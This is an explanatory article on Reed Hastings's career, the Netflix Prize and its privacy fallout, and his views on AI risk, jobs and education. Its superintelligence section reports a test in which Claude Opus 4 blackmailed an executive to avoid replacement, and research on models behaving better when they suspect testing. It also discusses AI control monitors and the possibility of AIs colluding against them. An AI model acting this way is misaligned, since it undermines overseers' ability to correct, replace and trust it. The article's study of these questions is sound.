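# Reed Hastings on artificial intelligence: his career, his views and his seat on Anthropic's board

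## From AI student to Netflix: Hastings's career and the Netflix Prize

Reed Hastings (born 1960) is an American businessman who co-founded Netflix in 1997 and ran it for 25 years, first as a DVD-by-mail company and later as a streaming service. People listen to him on artificial intelligence partly because he took a master's degree in the subject in the 1980s, and partly because he has sat since May 2025 on the board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Since his degree he has founded and run companies and worked in education philanthropy, but he has not worked as an AI researcher.

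Hastings graduated in mathematics from Bowdoin College, in Maine, in 1983, then taught high-school mathematics for the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer programme. In 1988 he earned a master's in computer science from Stanford, specialising in AI. According to the biography in Stanford Law School's *Reed Hastings*, he founded Pure Software, which made tools for programmers, in 1991. The company went public in 1995, and Rational Software acquired it in 1997, the year Netflix began.

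He left Netflix in stages. He made Ted Sarandos his co-CEO, then in January 2023 gave Greg Peters the same title and became chair of the board. Hastings told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Reed Hastings on life after Netflix and the coming ‘creative destruction’*, that this step cut his working week from 70 hours to one. In April 2026 he announced that he would not stand for re-election as a director. He gave philanthropy "and other pursuits" as the reason, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Reed Hastings’s exit from $455 billion Netflix ‘had nothing to do with’*. Netflix had just abandoned a bid for Warner Bros., and an analyst asked whether the two events were connected. Sarandos denied it and said Hastings had championed the bid. The investor Jay Hoag took over as chairman after the annual meeting in June, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Netflix's Jay Hoag Replaces Reed Hastings as Board Chair*.

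### Rules and learning

Much of the AI that universities taught in the 1980s used rules written by hand. Programmers asked experts how they made decisions, wrote the answers down as if-then statements, and built a program that chained the statements together. A film recommender of this kind might contain the rule "if a customer has rented three westerns this month, offer a fourth". Anyone can read such a rule and see why the program did what it did. But somebody has to think of every rule, the exceptions multiply, and people cannot state much of what they know, such as how they recognise a friend's face.

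For a system that learns from data, the programmer instead supplies a general formula full of adjustable numbers and a procedure that changes those numbers whenever the formula's output differs from a known answer. After enough examples, the adjusted numbers replace hand-written rules, usually in a form that nobody can read. The method depends entirely on having examples. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a Caltech professor who assigned his students the Netflix problem described below, wrote in a sidebar to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) that when the data fall short "nothing can be done but make guesses".

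In December 2025 Hastings said that the theory he had learned as a student was false. That is too harsh on hand-written rules as a tool, since tax software and much else still runs on them. But he was right about how to make machines see, translate or hold a conversation. Today's language models learn from data, and nobody has built anything comparable from hand-written rules. Some researchers were already training small neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells, while Hastings was at Stanford in the 1980s, though they had far less data and computing power than their successors.

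The terms "superintelligence" and "alignment" come up throughout Hastings's statements on AI. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and intentions. The shift from rules to learning makes alignment harder because a programmer can read a rule, but has to test a learned system to find out what it has learned from the chosen examples and measure of success.

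### The contest

Hastings encountered this kind of learning again at Netflix, whose recommendation system, Cinematch, predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. According to Sill, Hastings tried to improve it himself over Christmas 2005, using spreadsheets of customer data, but soon concluded that the task was beyond his abilities. In *Box office boffo for brainiacs*, Hastings similarly told Copeland (2009) that he skied in Utah by day and wrote computer models at night, but "didn't get anywhere".

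On October 2, 2006, Netflix offered outsiders $1 million for an algorithm that beat Cinematch by at least 10%. Copeland wrote that Hastings "cooked up" the contest, whereas Sill, who competed in it, credits Netflix with the decision. Hastings probably had the idea, or at least backed it as chief executive. He handed over the cheque in 2009. There is no sign that he designed the scoring or contributed to any of the methods described below.

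The contest was a problem in collaborative filtering, which means predicting what a person will like from the ratings of many other people. Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films and television series. Each rating came with a title, a date and a customer number in place of a name. The ratings covered little more than 1% of the roughly 8.5 billion possible pairs of customer and title. Contestants had to predict a further 2,817,131 ratings that Netflix held back (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009, *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*).

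Netflix split those hidden ratings at random into two halves. It scored entries on one half, the quiz set, and posted the results on a public leaderboard. It kept the scores on the other half, the test set, secret and used them to pick the winner. A team therefore could not win by submitting repeatedly and tuning its system to the leaderboard. The hidden ratings were also harder than average to predict. Koren (2009) explained in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that they came from the last few films each customer had rated, so customers who rated few films carried far more weight than in the published data.

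The yardstick was root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of how far predictions miss in which large misses count for more. To compute it, square each miss, average the squares, and take the square root. Here are two imaginary models on three invented ratings:

| Film | True rating | Model A predicts | Squared miss | Model B predicts | Squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
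| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average of squares | | | 0.75 | | 1.42 |
| RMSE | | | 0.87 | | 1.19 |

Both models miss by 2.5 stars in total. Model B scores worse because it makes most of its error on a single film.

Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test set, and winning the $1 million prize required 0.8572 or less. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) and Netflix's own engineers give both figures. On the quiz set, the corresponding numbers were 0.9514 and 0.8563, which is why accounts of the contest seem to disagree in the third decimal place. On either set, the required reduction in the typical error was less than a tenth of a star.

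### Predicting a rating from two short lists

A sensible prediction starts with average ratings, before considering personal taste. Koren gives the example of predicting how a customer called Joe would rate *Titanic*. If the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, the starting estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

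Matrix factorisation, the leading technique of the contest, then adjusts the prediction for Joe's taste. It gives every film a short list of numbers and every customer a list of the same length. In an invented example, *Titanic* has the list (1.0, 0.5) and Joe has (−0.6, 0.4). One could read the first number as romance, which Joe dislikes, and the second as spectacle, which he enjoys. Multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding the results gives 1.0 × −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4, which lowers the prediction from 3.9 to 3.5 stars.

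Nobody specifies that the numbers stand for romance or spectacle, however. The system learns them from the ratings instead of following if-then rules. The lists start with arbitrary values. If Joe actually gave *Titanic* 3 stars, the prediction of 3.5 was too high, so the training procedure shifts the numbers in both lists slightly to lower it. It then moves to the next known rating, and goes through the data many times. A penalty on large numbers keeps the system from memorising quirks of the ratings it has already seen. Sill found that some of the resulting numbers had an obvious meaning, such as one that separated teen comedies like *American Pie* from *Citizen Kane*. But with a hundred or more numbers per film, most had no meaning anyone could name.

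Brandyn Webb, a programmer who competed as "Simon Funk", brought the technique to the contest and described his method on his website. Other contestants adopted and extended it.

### Why a blend of many models won

No single model came close to a 10% improvement. The top teams combined many models, because averaging predictions can cancel out errors that the models don't share. If one model predicts 3 stars and another predicts 5 for a film that the customer rates 4, each is off by one star, but their average is exactly right.

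Blending models helps more when the models are more different. Matrix factorisation had an RMSE of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, had 0.8990. *Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012) reported that a blend of the two reached 0.88. If their errors had been unrelated, a plain average of their predictions would have reached about 0.63, so the two models mostly went wrong on the same ratings. No model can remove some of that shared error, because people may give the same film different ratings on different days. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* noted that the limit this sets on accuracy was fairly close to the prize threshold, which may explain why the last small improvements took so long.

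Contestants therefore looked for models that were different, even if they were inaccurate. Sill's favourite used only the day of the week, since customers were slightly more likely to give poor ratings on Mondays. It was useless alone, but it picked up something the other models had missed. Töscher and colleagues went further and trained each new model to improve the blend, regardless of its own score. They kept training some models after their individual accuracy began to fall, because the blend was still getting better.

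Teams merged for the same reason. BellKor, a group from AT&T's research laboratory, won the first annual progress prize in 2007 by combining 107 algorithms for an 8.43% improvement. It later joined with two Austrians and then with two Canadians who had no formal training in machine learning. The merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the 10% mark on June 26, 2009, which started a final 30-day period in which any team could submit a better result. Rivals totaling about 30 people also merged to form The Ensemble, whose entry Sill called "a blend of blends of blends of blends".

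The Ensemble finished first on the public leaderboard, with a score of 0.8553 to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos's 0.8554. On the hidden test set both teams scored 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Under the rules, scores counted to four decimal places and a tie went to the earlier entry, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars. It had submitted 20 minutes earlier, according to Sill, who was on the losing team, or 24 minutes earlier, according to Copeland.

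### What Netflix used

At the award ceremony in September 2009, Hastings told Copeland that the winning approach should make Netflix's recommendations twice as good, but Netflix never deployed the full winning system.

Netflix did use two algorithms from the contest's first year. Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico wrote that the company took matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine from BellKor's 2007 entry and rebuilt them. The originals could handle 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and they could not adapt as customers added new ones. Those two algorithms alone supplied about three quarters of the improvement the prize required. The engineers also tested some of the new methods from the final system, which blended hundreds of models, and found that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

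Netflix's business had also changed with the launch of streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. Streaming customers chose films to watch that evening rather than days ahead, and Netflix could see whether they finished them, which it couldn't do with DVDs. Predicting star ratings mattered less once the company could observe what people watched. Netflix later dropped the five-star scale, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

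The contest's measure, RMSE, also had a weakness. Amatriain called it a "proxy question" that Netflix chose because it was easy to measure. Koren refined the starting estimate with the date of each rating and the number of films the customer had rated that day, but added no information about which kinds of film the customer liked. His formula scored 0.9278 on the quiz set, better than Cinematch's 0.9514, yet he pointed out that it could not produce personal recommendations. A contestant could gain a good part of the 10% by modelling how people give out stars, which does little to help anyone find a film.

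Sill gave the contest more credit in 2010, writing that many of the winning techniques had gone into Cinematch and that customer loyalty had risen. The engineers, who were closer to the work, later named only the two algorithms. None of them reported anything close to the doubling that Hastings expected. The contest still looks like good value, because thousands of people worked on Netflix's problem and the company was still using two of the resulting algorithms years later.

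### The "anonymous" customers

Netflix assured the public that the contest data contained no private information. It had removed names and published only a sample, and it said it had altered some of the ratings. Its website said that even customers who knew all their own ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data".

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), two computer scientists at the University of Texas, showed otherwise in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. They asked how much an attacker would have to know about a customer to find that person's record. Their program compares the few ratings the attacker knows with every record in the data. It scores each record on how closely its stars and dates match, and gives more weight to obscure films because far fewer people have rated them. It reports a match only if the best record scores much higher than the next best.

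The program could identify customers from very little information. It could single out 99% of the records from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were accurate only to within two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Without any dates, it could still identify 84% of customers from eight films outside the 500 most-rated, as long as six were correct. The method works because hardly any customer in the data had ratings closely resembling anyone else's, so a handful of films can identify someone. Netflix also seemed to have altered few of the ratings. When the researchers checked the records of two acquaintances, they found that at most 1 of 306 ratings differed in one case and 5 of 229 in the other.

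These percentages assume that the attacker already has the ratings. To show where they might come from, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen people who had posted public reviews on the Internet Movie Database and looked for them in the Netflix data. They found two very strong matches. This was a proof of concept on a tiny sample, and the researchers could not confirm the identities. But if the matches were right, reviewing a few films in public had exposed every rating in each person's Netflix record, including ones that hinted at politics, religion and attitudes to homosexuality.

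Netflix still planned a second $1 million contest, which Hastings outlined on the day of the award ceremony. It would have focused on customers who never rate films and used more revealing data. This data would have included gender and ZIP codes, according to Lentini's *Netflix Cancels Contest On Privacy Concerns* (2010). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, contacted Netflix in October 2009. Customers also sued, alleging that the first data release had broken a federal law against disclosing what people rent, as the Associated Press reported in *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010).

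Netflix cancelled the contest on March 12, 2010. Neil Hunt, the chief product officer, made the announcement, which KDnuggets reprinted in *Next Neflix Prize cancelled due to privacy concerns* (2010). *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit* (Lohr, 2010) reported the settlement of the lawsuit the same day. The commission closed its inquiry without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law. In the closing letter, Mithal (2010), an official in the commission's privacy division, wrote that Netflix had promised to give any future data set only to researchers who had signed a contract limiting its use.

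Netflix had had plenty of warning. In a 2010 open letter, Narayanan and Shmatikov reminded the company that they had published the first draft of their de-anonymization paper two weeks after the original data came out. That was almost three years before Hastings presented the second contest. It is unclear whether he had read the draft.

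## What Hastings says about superintelligence, jobs and abundance

Hastings made his fullest public case about the danger of superintelligence in December 2025, at the Economic Club of New York. David Westin interviewed him there for Bloomberg's *Netflix Co-Founder Reed Hastings Talks AI, Future of TV*. The argument has three steps:

1. Neanderthals were physically stronger than *Homo sapiens*, but *Homo sapiens* came to dominate through greater intelligence.
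2. AI may keep getting smarter, while human evolution is far too slow to keep pace.
3. Superintelligence could therefore threaten humans as a species.

Hastings qualified this by saying that evolution selected animals for dominance, while AI has no such history. He also said that developers can train AIs to care about people, and that people can use other AIs against any that turn hostile.

### Neanderthals and machines

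The first step is less certain than it sounds. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe, so *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to their extinction. But Neanderthal brains were about as large as modern ones, and researchers still disagree about how much intelligence mattered. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups. Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated such populations in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and chance could have caused the extinction even if *Homo sapiens* had no advantage. The two groups also interbred, and most people with ancestry outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

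Hastings could make the same point with gorillas instead of the disputed case of the Neanderthals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide to do with their forests. And if *Homo sapiens* outcompeted the Neanderthals through larger, better-connected groups, AI looks no safer, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model and pass on what one copy learns to all the others.

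The second step is right that evolution does nothing noticeable in a few decades. But people also become more capable through tools and institutions, and AI is one of those tools. The gap that matters is between an AI system and people helped by other AI systems, and his second remedy addresses that gap.

Going from "smarter" to "dominant" also assumes that intelligence can be turned into power. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI, defended that assumption on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He argued that if an AI were to humans as humans are to ants, whoever had it could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now and would "probably have a decisive advantage" over everyone else. The weak point of this argument is that it relies on a very large gap in intelligence. An AI only somewhat better than the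 best human scientists would still have to wait for experiments, factories and deliveries, which would give people time to notice and respond.

### Would an AI want power?

Hastings's qualification removes one reason to fear AI. Stags fight for rank because their ancestors who fought left more offspring, and language models did not evolve that way.

But Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine could seek power without any instinct for it, an idea philosophers now call instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure a disease. It is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more money and computing power. The same is true if its goal is to win at chess or sell paper clips. Almost any goal therefore gives a capable planner some reason to resist shutdown and gather resources.

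Critics of the argument stress that "some reason" is weaker than "will". An AI might pursue only short, limited tasks, or might care more about obeying its operators than about finishing. Today's models also learn from human writing, and much of what they do looks more like imitation than single-minded pursuit of a goal. Still, in June 2025 Anthropic found something close to what Omohundro predicted. Its researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. In one test, a model read e-mails revealing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the test does show that a model can threaten a person to avoid being replaced, even though evolution never selected it for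 dominance.

### Training AIs to care, and setting them to watch each other

A joint experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, gives partial evidence of how well the first remedy works. In September 2025 they reported training two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against acting covertly, for example by hiding information from the user. In tests designed to provoke covert behaviour, the rate for one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also became more likely to remark that they were being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better for that reason alone. The researchers could not tell how much of this large improvement would remain when the models were not being observed.

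Rule-following is also easier to test than caring. A model can learn which answers its trainers reward without acquiring any concern for people, and in ordinary situations it behaves just like a model that does care. The two would behave differently in situations that training never covered, and a superintelligence would presumably face many of those.

The second remedy has a working counterpart in AI control, in which a weaker, trusted model checks the output of a stronger, untrusted one and passes anything suspicious to a human. As with the blended models in the Netflix Prize, adding monitors helps only if their errors differ. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Models from different companies learn from similar text by similar methods, so they probably miss some of the same attacks.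 Hostile and friendly AIs might also cooperate.

Both remedies are research programmes that already reduce some risks. But no one has shown that either works on a system smarter than the people supervising it, which is the case that worries Hastings.

### From "survival" to "not as dire as that"

Hastings's tone on AI has softened. In March 2025, the month of his gift to Bowdoin College, he spoke of "fighting for the survival of humanity". Two months later, in his statement on joining Anthropic's board, he was optimistic about AI's benefits but also mentioned its "economic, social, and safety challenges". In December he said things were "not as dire as that", and in April 2026 he told the *Possible* podcast that the next 20 years would be "super exciting".

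Hastings's board seat doesn't obviously explain his cheerfulness, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talks about catastrophe more than most people in the industry. Hastings was also speaking on different occasions, and he never gave a probability that could be compared between them. On an education podcast, he said both that these were exciting times and that "it's not clear that it will turn out for the benefit of humans" (Horn, *Netflix's Reed Hastings on the Impact of AI on Schools*).

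The April conversation seems to explain how he holds both views. According to an automated summary of the episode, *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings* (2026), he put AI's dangers into two categories. The first is a catastrophic "Skynet" scenario, named after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He considers it unlikely but wants people to treat it like nuclear war, because civilisation could not recover. The second is misuse, in which people use AI to make biological weapons or break into computers. He thinks the industry can deal with this through technical safeguards and, eventually, regulation. The summary garbles other parts of the conversation, so the wording may not be his.

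The reasoning about catastrophe is sound. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from accidents, but no one can learn from an accident that nobody survives. Even a small chance of one can therefore justify a lot of prevention, and someone who thinks disaster unlikely can consistently call preventing it a fight for survival.

His confidence about misuse is harder to share. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out by AI without substantial human intervention. That supports Hastings's view, but such safeguards protect only the systems of companies that install them, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. The categories also overlap, because an engineered pandemic would be misuse and civilisation might not recover from that either.

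### Thirty-two times better

In August 2026 Hastings told Edgecliffe-Johnson that AI had been getting "roughly twice as good every year" for a decade, and that if this continued it would be "32 times smarter [and] more effective" in five years. Five doublings do make a 32-fold increase, but it is unclear what is doubling.

The measure can't be a test score, because a model that answers 60% of questions correctly can't double a score that stops at 100%. One could count errors instead. If they halved every year, a model that gets 32 answers in 1,000 wrong would get one wrong after five years. That would be extremely useful, but few people would call the model 32 times smarter.

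The length of task that AI can handle is a better candidate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. They found that the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Over five years that rate would give a factor of about 380, far more than the 32 from Hastings's doubling. Prices have fallen even faster. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while two years of Hastings's doubling would give a factor of four.

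The figure of 32 is therefore either meaningless or too low, depending on the measure. It works as a way to tell chief executives that next year's AI will be much better than this year's, but it doesn't support any precise forecast.

Hastings compared AI's progress to doubling a company's workforce each year. An employer, he said, could "cut your workforce in half" and stay in the same business, or use the extra capacity to attack competitors. He expects many companies to attack each other, in what he called "the great act of creative destruction".

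That comparison assumes that AI speeds up everything a company does. Suppose it makes half of the work in a 100-hour project 32 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The first 50 hours shrink to about 1.6, but the project still takes 51.6 hours, so the company is less than twice as fast. Meetings, approvals, deliveries and customers' delays limit its speed. Demand limits expansion too. One insurer can grow by taking customers from another, but insurers can't all grow at once unless people buy more insurance.

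Hastings has also described a much slower future, in which AI advances as medicine has against cancer, gradually and without a single breakthrough, because many separate obstacles each need their own solution. He told Horn that whether AI overtakes human thinking in two years or 20 is "in the noise" compared with the fact that it will. That may be true for the long-run fate of the species, but the difference is enormous for almost everything else he talks about. With 20 years instead of two, researchers would have ten times as long to make AI safe, and a 45-year-old accountant could reach retirement.

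### Radiologists and programmers

Radiology is Hastings's main evidence that jobs can survive AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. According to the summary, Hastings said on *Possible* that the US has 35,000 radiologists and needs 40,000. AI reads the scans, a human approves the result, scans cost less, and doctors order more of them.

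Economists call this elastic demand, meaning that people buy a lot more of something when it gets cheaper. Suppose a hospital does 100 scans a day and a radiologist spends ten minutes on each, for a total of 1,000 minutes. If AI cuts the time to six minutes, the same 100 scans take only 600 minutes, and four in ten radiologists are not needed. But if cheaper scanning raises the number of scans to 167 a day, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before, and if the number rises further, it has to hire more.

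The radiology example holds only while radiologists still spend time on each scan. If hospitals and regulators let AI report scans alone, no rise in demand for scans will keep those radiologists busy. Hastings told Horn that AI is "on track to be better than us at basically all aspects of thinking". If he is right, radiology shows what happens when a job is partly automated, but is a poor guide to what happens when automation is complete.

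He regards software engineering as the early warning for other professions. It makes sense for AI to reach programmers first, since code is text and a computer can run it to see whether it works. He still doesn't expect the occupation to vanish. *Reed Hastings says AI will drive a return to humanities* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he sees "a substantial chance" that many companies will employ fewer software engineers while demand for software creates openings elsewhere, which is the same argument as the one about radiology. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, went much further in February 2026 and predicted that the job title might disappear by the end of the year.

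The available data show trouble mainly for beginners. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited figures from the jobs website Indeed showing that the share of technology job postings open to people with two to four years' experience fell from 46% in mid-2022 to 40% in mid-2025. That share could have fallen simply because employers wanted more senior staff, and mid-2022 was near the end of a hiring boom. Payroll records are better evidence. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that the number of employed software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while older developers' employment had held up. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of the drop, though the economists found a similar gap between young and old workers in other occupations exposed to AI, such as customer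 service.

These figures fit Amodei's warning better than they fit the radiology story. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That candour was part of what drew Hastings to Anthropic, according to Graham Bensinger's website, which promoted a March 2026 interview with Hastings. The site describes the warning as a possible loss of 20% of white-collar jobs, which is probably a muddled version. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to say whether he was right. But a profession can grow overall and still stop hiring beginners, in which case Hastings's reassurance about total demand won't help someone looking for a first job.

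### Thinking and feeling

Hastings bases these forecasts on a distinction between thinking and feeling. He told Horn that AI will do for thinking what the bulldozer did for digging, but that "it doesn't do it for feeling". He expects AI to advance fastest in structured problem-solving, such as software and medicine (Shibu, 2026, *Netflix Cofounder Predicts That This Unexpected Field Will Experience a Resurgence*). On *Possible*, he guessed that law would be the most affected profession, because it is verbal and formulaic, and that entertainment would be the least affected. "You're not going to watch a basketball game of robots," he said. He also thinks plumbers and electricians are safe for about 20 years because robots improve slowly. After two decades of work, self-driving cars cover less than 1% of the miles people travel.

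The basketball line is persuasive, but only for work where the audience cares who is doing it. Computers have played better chess than any human since the 1990s, and people still watch humans play. Most jobs in entertainment, however, are out of the audience's sight. Hastings himself expects AI to make crowd scenes and visual effects cheaper, and extras and effects artists earn their living from those. His successor Ted Sarandos said in What's on Netflix's *Netflix Co-CEO Ted Sarandos Talks AI* that AI trained on a film's own footage can supply a missing shot, which saves bringing everyone back to the set. He also doubted that stories made entirely by AI would work.

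Hastings was less relaxed about the business a month earlier, in March 2026. In an interview reported in TheWrap's *Netflix’s Reed Hastings Says Streamer’s Biggest Threat Is YouTube’s AI Content*, he said that AI might make free YouTube videos "cool and sexy enough" to take up all of young people's time. The two statements are compatible if by "least affected" he means that people will always want entertainment, though they may stop paying Netflix for it. That would offer little reassurance to people who work for studios.

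Elsewhere the line between thinking and feeling is blurred. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit and compared doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. Health professionals who didn't know the source of each reply rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers typing short replies, so the study didn't show them at their best. Still, a machine that feels nothing can evidently write replies that seem kind, and in some jobs that may be all the customer wants. Hastings's division holds up better where people want another person to be present, as they may with a teacher, a nurse or a coach.

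### Abundance, and who gets it

Despite this disruption, Hastings said on *Possible* that he expects the next 20 years to "usher in this era of abundance". The summary of that conversation lists AI-assisted nuclear fusion, better solar power and batteries, houses built by robots, AI doctors, and one-on-one AI tutors that adapt to what each student gets right or wrong. Costs would fall across many industries, freeing people to work on new problems.

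Some of this could come quickly, because software is cheap to copy. Once an AI doctor works, serving another patient costs very little. Houses and power stations, however, need land, permits, materials and construction, and cheaper building won't do much for prices in cities where land is the main expense. The prediction of abundant housing also conflicts with his advice about the trades. If robots can't replace plumbers for 20 years, they won't build many complete houses in that time, so abundant housing will come after the era he describes.

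Hastings says the political challenge is to share the gains between rich and poor people and between countries. He expects the US and China to dominate AI and admitted he has no great solution for smaller countries, beyond urging them to adopt the technology quickly. He said the first step was to recognise how interconnected people are and look for outcomes in which everyone wins. That is an attitude more than a policy, and he does not appear to have proposed a tax, a benefit or a form of public ownership to move money from those who gain to those who lose. This matters because the losses could come before the gains. A young programmer who can't find work in 2027 gets nothing from cheap fusion power in 2045, but can vote in the meantime, and enough such voters could block the technology that is supposed to produce the abundance.

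Hastings has said little about regulation. The *Possible* summary mentions it only as an eventual answer to misuse. But his comparison with nuclear war suggests that rules are needed to prevent catastrophe too, since governments have tried to prevent nuclear war with treaties and inspections as well as safer technology. Nate Soares, the president of Bourgon's institute, makes a similar case. He argued in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation, that superintelligence could kill everyone and that the US, China and other countries should join together to stop it. Fortune reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety rules. Hastings does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports that campaign or whether AI development should slow down.

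## What people should learn and how: AI in schools and the Bowdoin gift

Hastings thinks that once AI does much of the logical work, children should concentrate on emotional skills, which they mostly learn from other people. He wants software to teach them nearly everything else.

### Emotional skills and the humanities

Hastings made the case for emotional skills on *Possible* in April 2026. It builds on his division between logical and emotional work. Going by the automated summary, *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings*, the argument runs roughly like this:

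1. AI will do logical work, including much of biology and chemistry, faster and better than people, so jobs in those fields will be harder to get.
2. People will still want other people for work that involves feelings, such as teaching and leadership.
3. Pay depends on what is scarce, and emotional skills will be scarce.
4. Parents and schools should therefore put those skills first.

Hastings said that if he had a three-year-old today, he would be "doubling down on the emotional skills". He also told the podcast that science and engineering "practically took over Stanford University" and that universities might now shift back to history and literature, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

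There is decent evidence for the third step. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of US employment between 1980 and 2012. But employment and pay grew especially strongly in jobs that required both social and mathematical skill, which is a reason to teach both. Emotional skills could also become less scarce if parents follow Hastings's advice and unemployed programmers retrain as carers, because more people would then compete for the same emotional work.

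Children may still need as much science and mathematics, because the argument's first step is about jobs, and people also use what they learn at school to judge what others tell them. Someone who can't estimate won't notice that an AI-written budget is wrong by a factor of ten. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who co-hosts *Possible*, argued for continuing to study mathematics and systems thinking. Hastings's own position is also milder than "less science". He favours computer science over coding, and told Horn that schools should keep teaching a foundation of knowledge that doesn't depend on technology.

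The step from emotional skills to the humanities is the weakest part of Hastings's argument. History and literature students mostly read, summarise and argue in writing, which language models do well, and Hastings himself expects AI to hurt law most because law is verbal. His advice would make sense if reading novels made people better at understanding each other. Kidd and Castano (2013) reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction improved people's ability to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, but Panero and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with nearly 800 people and found no such effect. Years of reading may do more than a few pages. There are also many reasons to study history that don't depend on AI being bad at it.

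AI isn't obviously weak at emotional work either. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. But choosing the best reply to a grieving friend in a multiple-choice test is very different from sitting with that friend.

### From charter schools to DreamBox

Hastings worked on how schools teach long before he began talking about what they should teach. In 1998 he led and financed a campaign that made California loosen its limits on charter schools, which receive public money but run independently of school districts. He then helped start Aspire, a charter network that grew to 37 schools, and served on the state board of education from 2000 to 2004, according to *Disrupting the Education Monopoly*, Jacobs's 2015 profile in Education Next. In 2016 he started a $100 million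 education fund (Fortune, 2016).

Hastings said of his time on the state board, "There's very little to show for it." He was speaking at an education technology conference in April 2026, in a conversation that appears in Horn's *Reed Hastings on What It Will Take for AI to be Different*. New officials had dismantled programmes that were raising scores. This helps explain his preference for software and for charter schools, whose boards don't change with each election.

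His main software project was DreamBox Learning, a mathematics program for young children. When a child got stuck, the program asked a couple of questions and changed the next activities to suit the answers. Rocketship, a charter network that Hastings supported, was already using the program. In 2010 he bought the company through a gift of about $11 million to a non-profit, the Charter School Growth Fund, according to The Hechinger Report. He became chairman but told Jacobs he had "no financial interest". In 2021 the investment firm Evergreen Coast Capital agreed to buy a majority stake (DreamBox Learning, 2021).

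DreamBox seems to have helped a little. Wang and Woodworth (2011), of the research institute SRI International, ran a randomised trial with 583 kindergarten and first-grade pupils at Rocketship schools. After 16 weeks, pupils with more access to the program scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in mathematics, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Some of the gain may have come from extra time on mathematics rather than from the software's ability to adapt.

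Hastings said at the April conference that school districts wanted DreamBox to help children catch up, but asked the company to switch off the part that let children get ahead, because those children then became bored and disruptive in class. Shimabukuro (2026) published this and other extracts from the talk. Rocketship tried to redesign the classroom by putting up to 115 pupils in one room with three teachers and a coach. Scores then fell and teachers quit.

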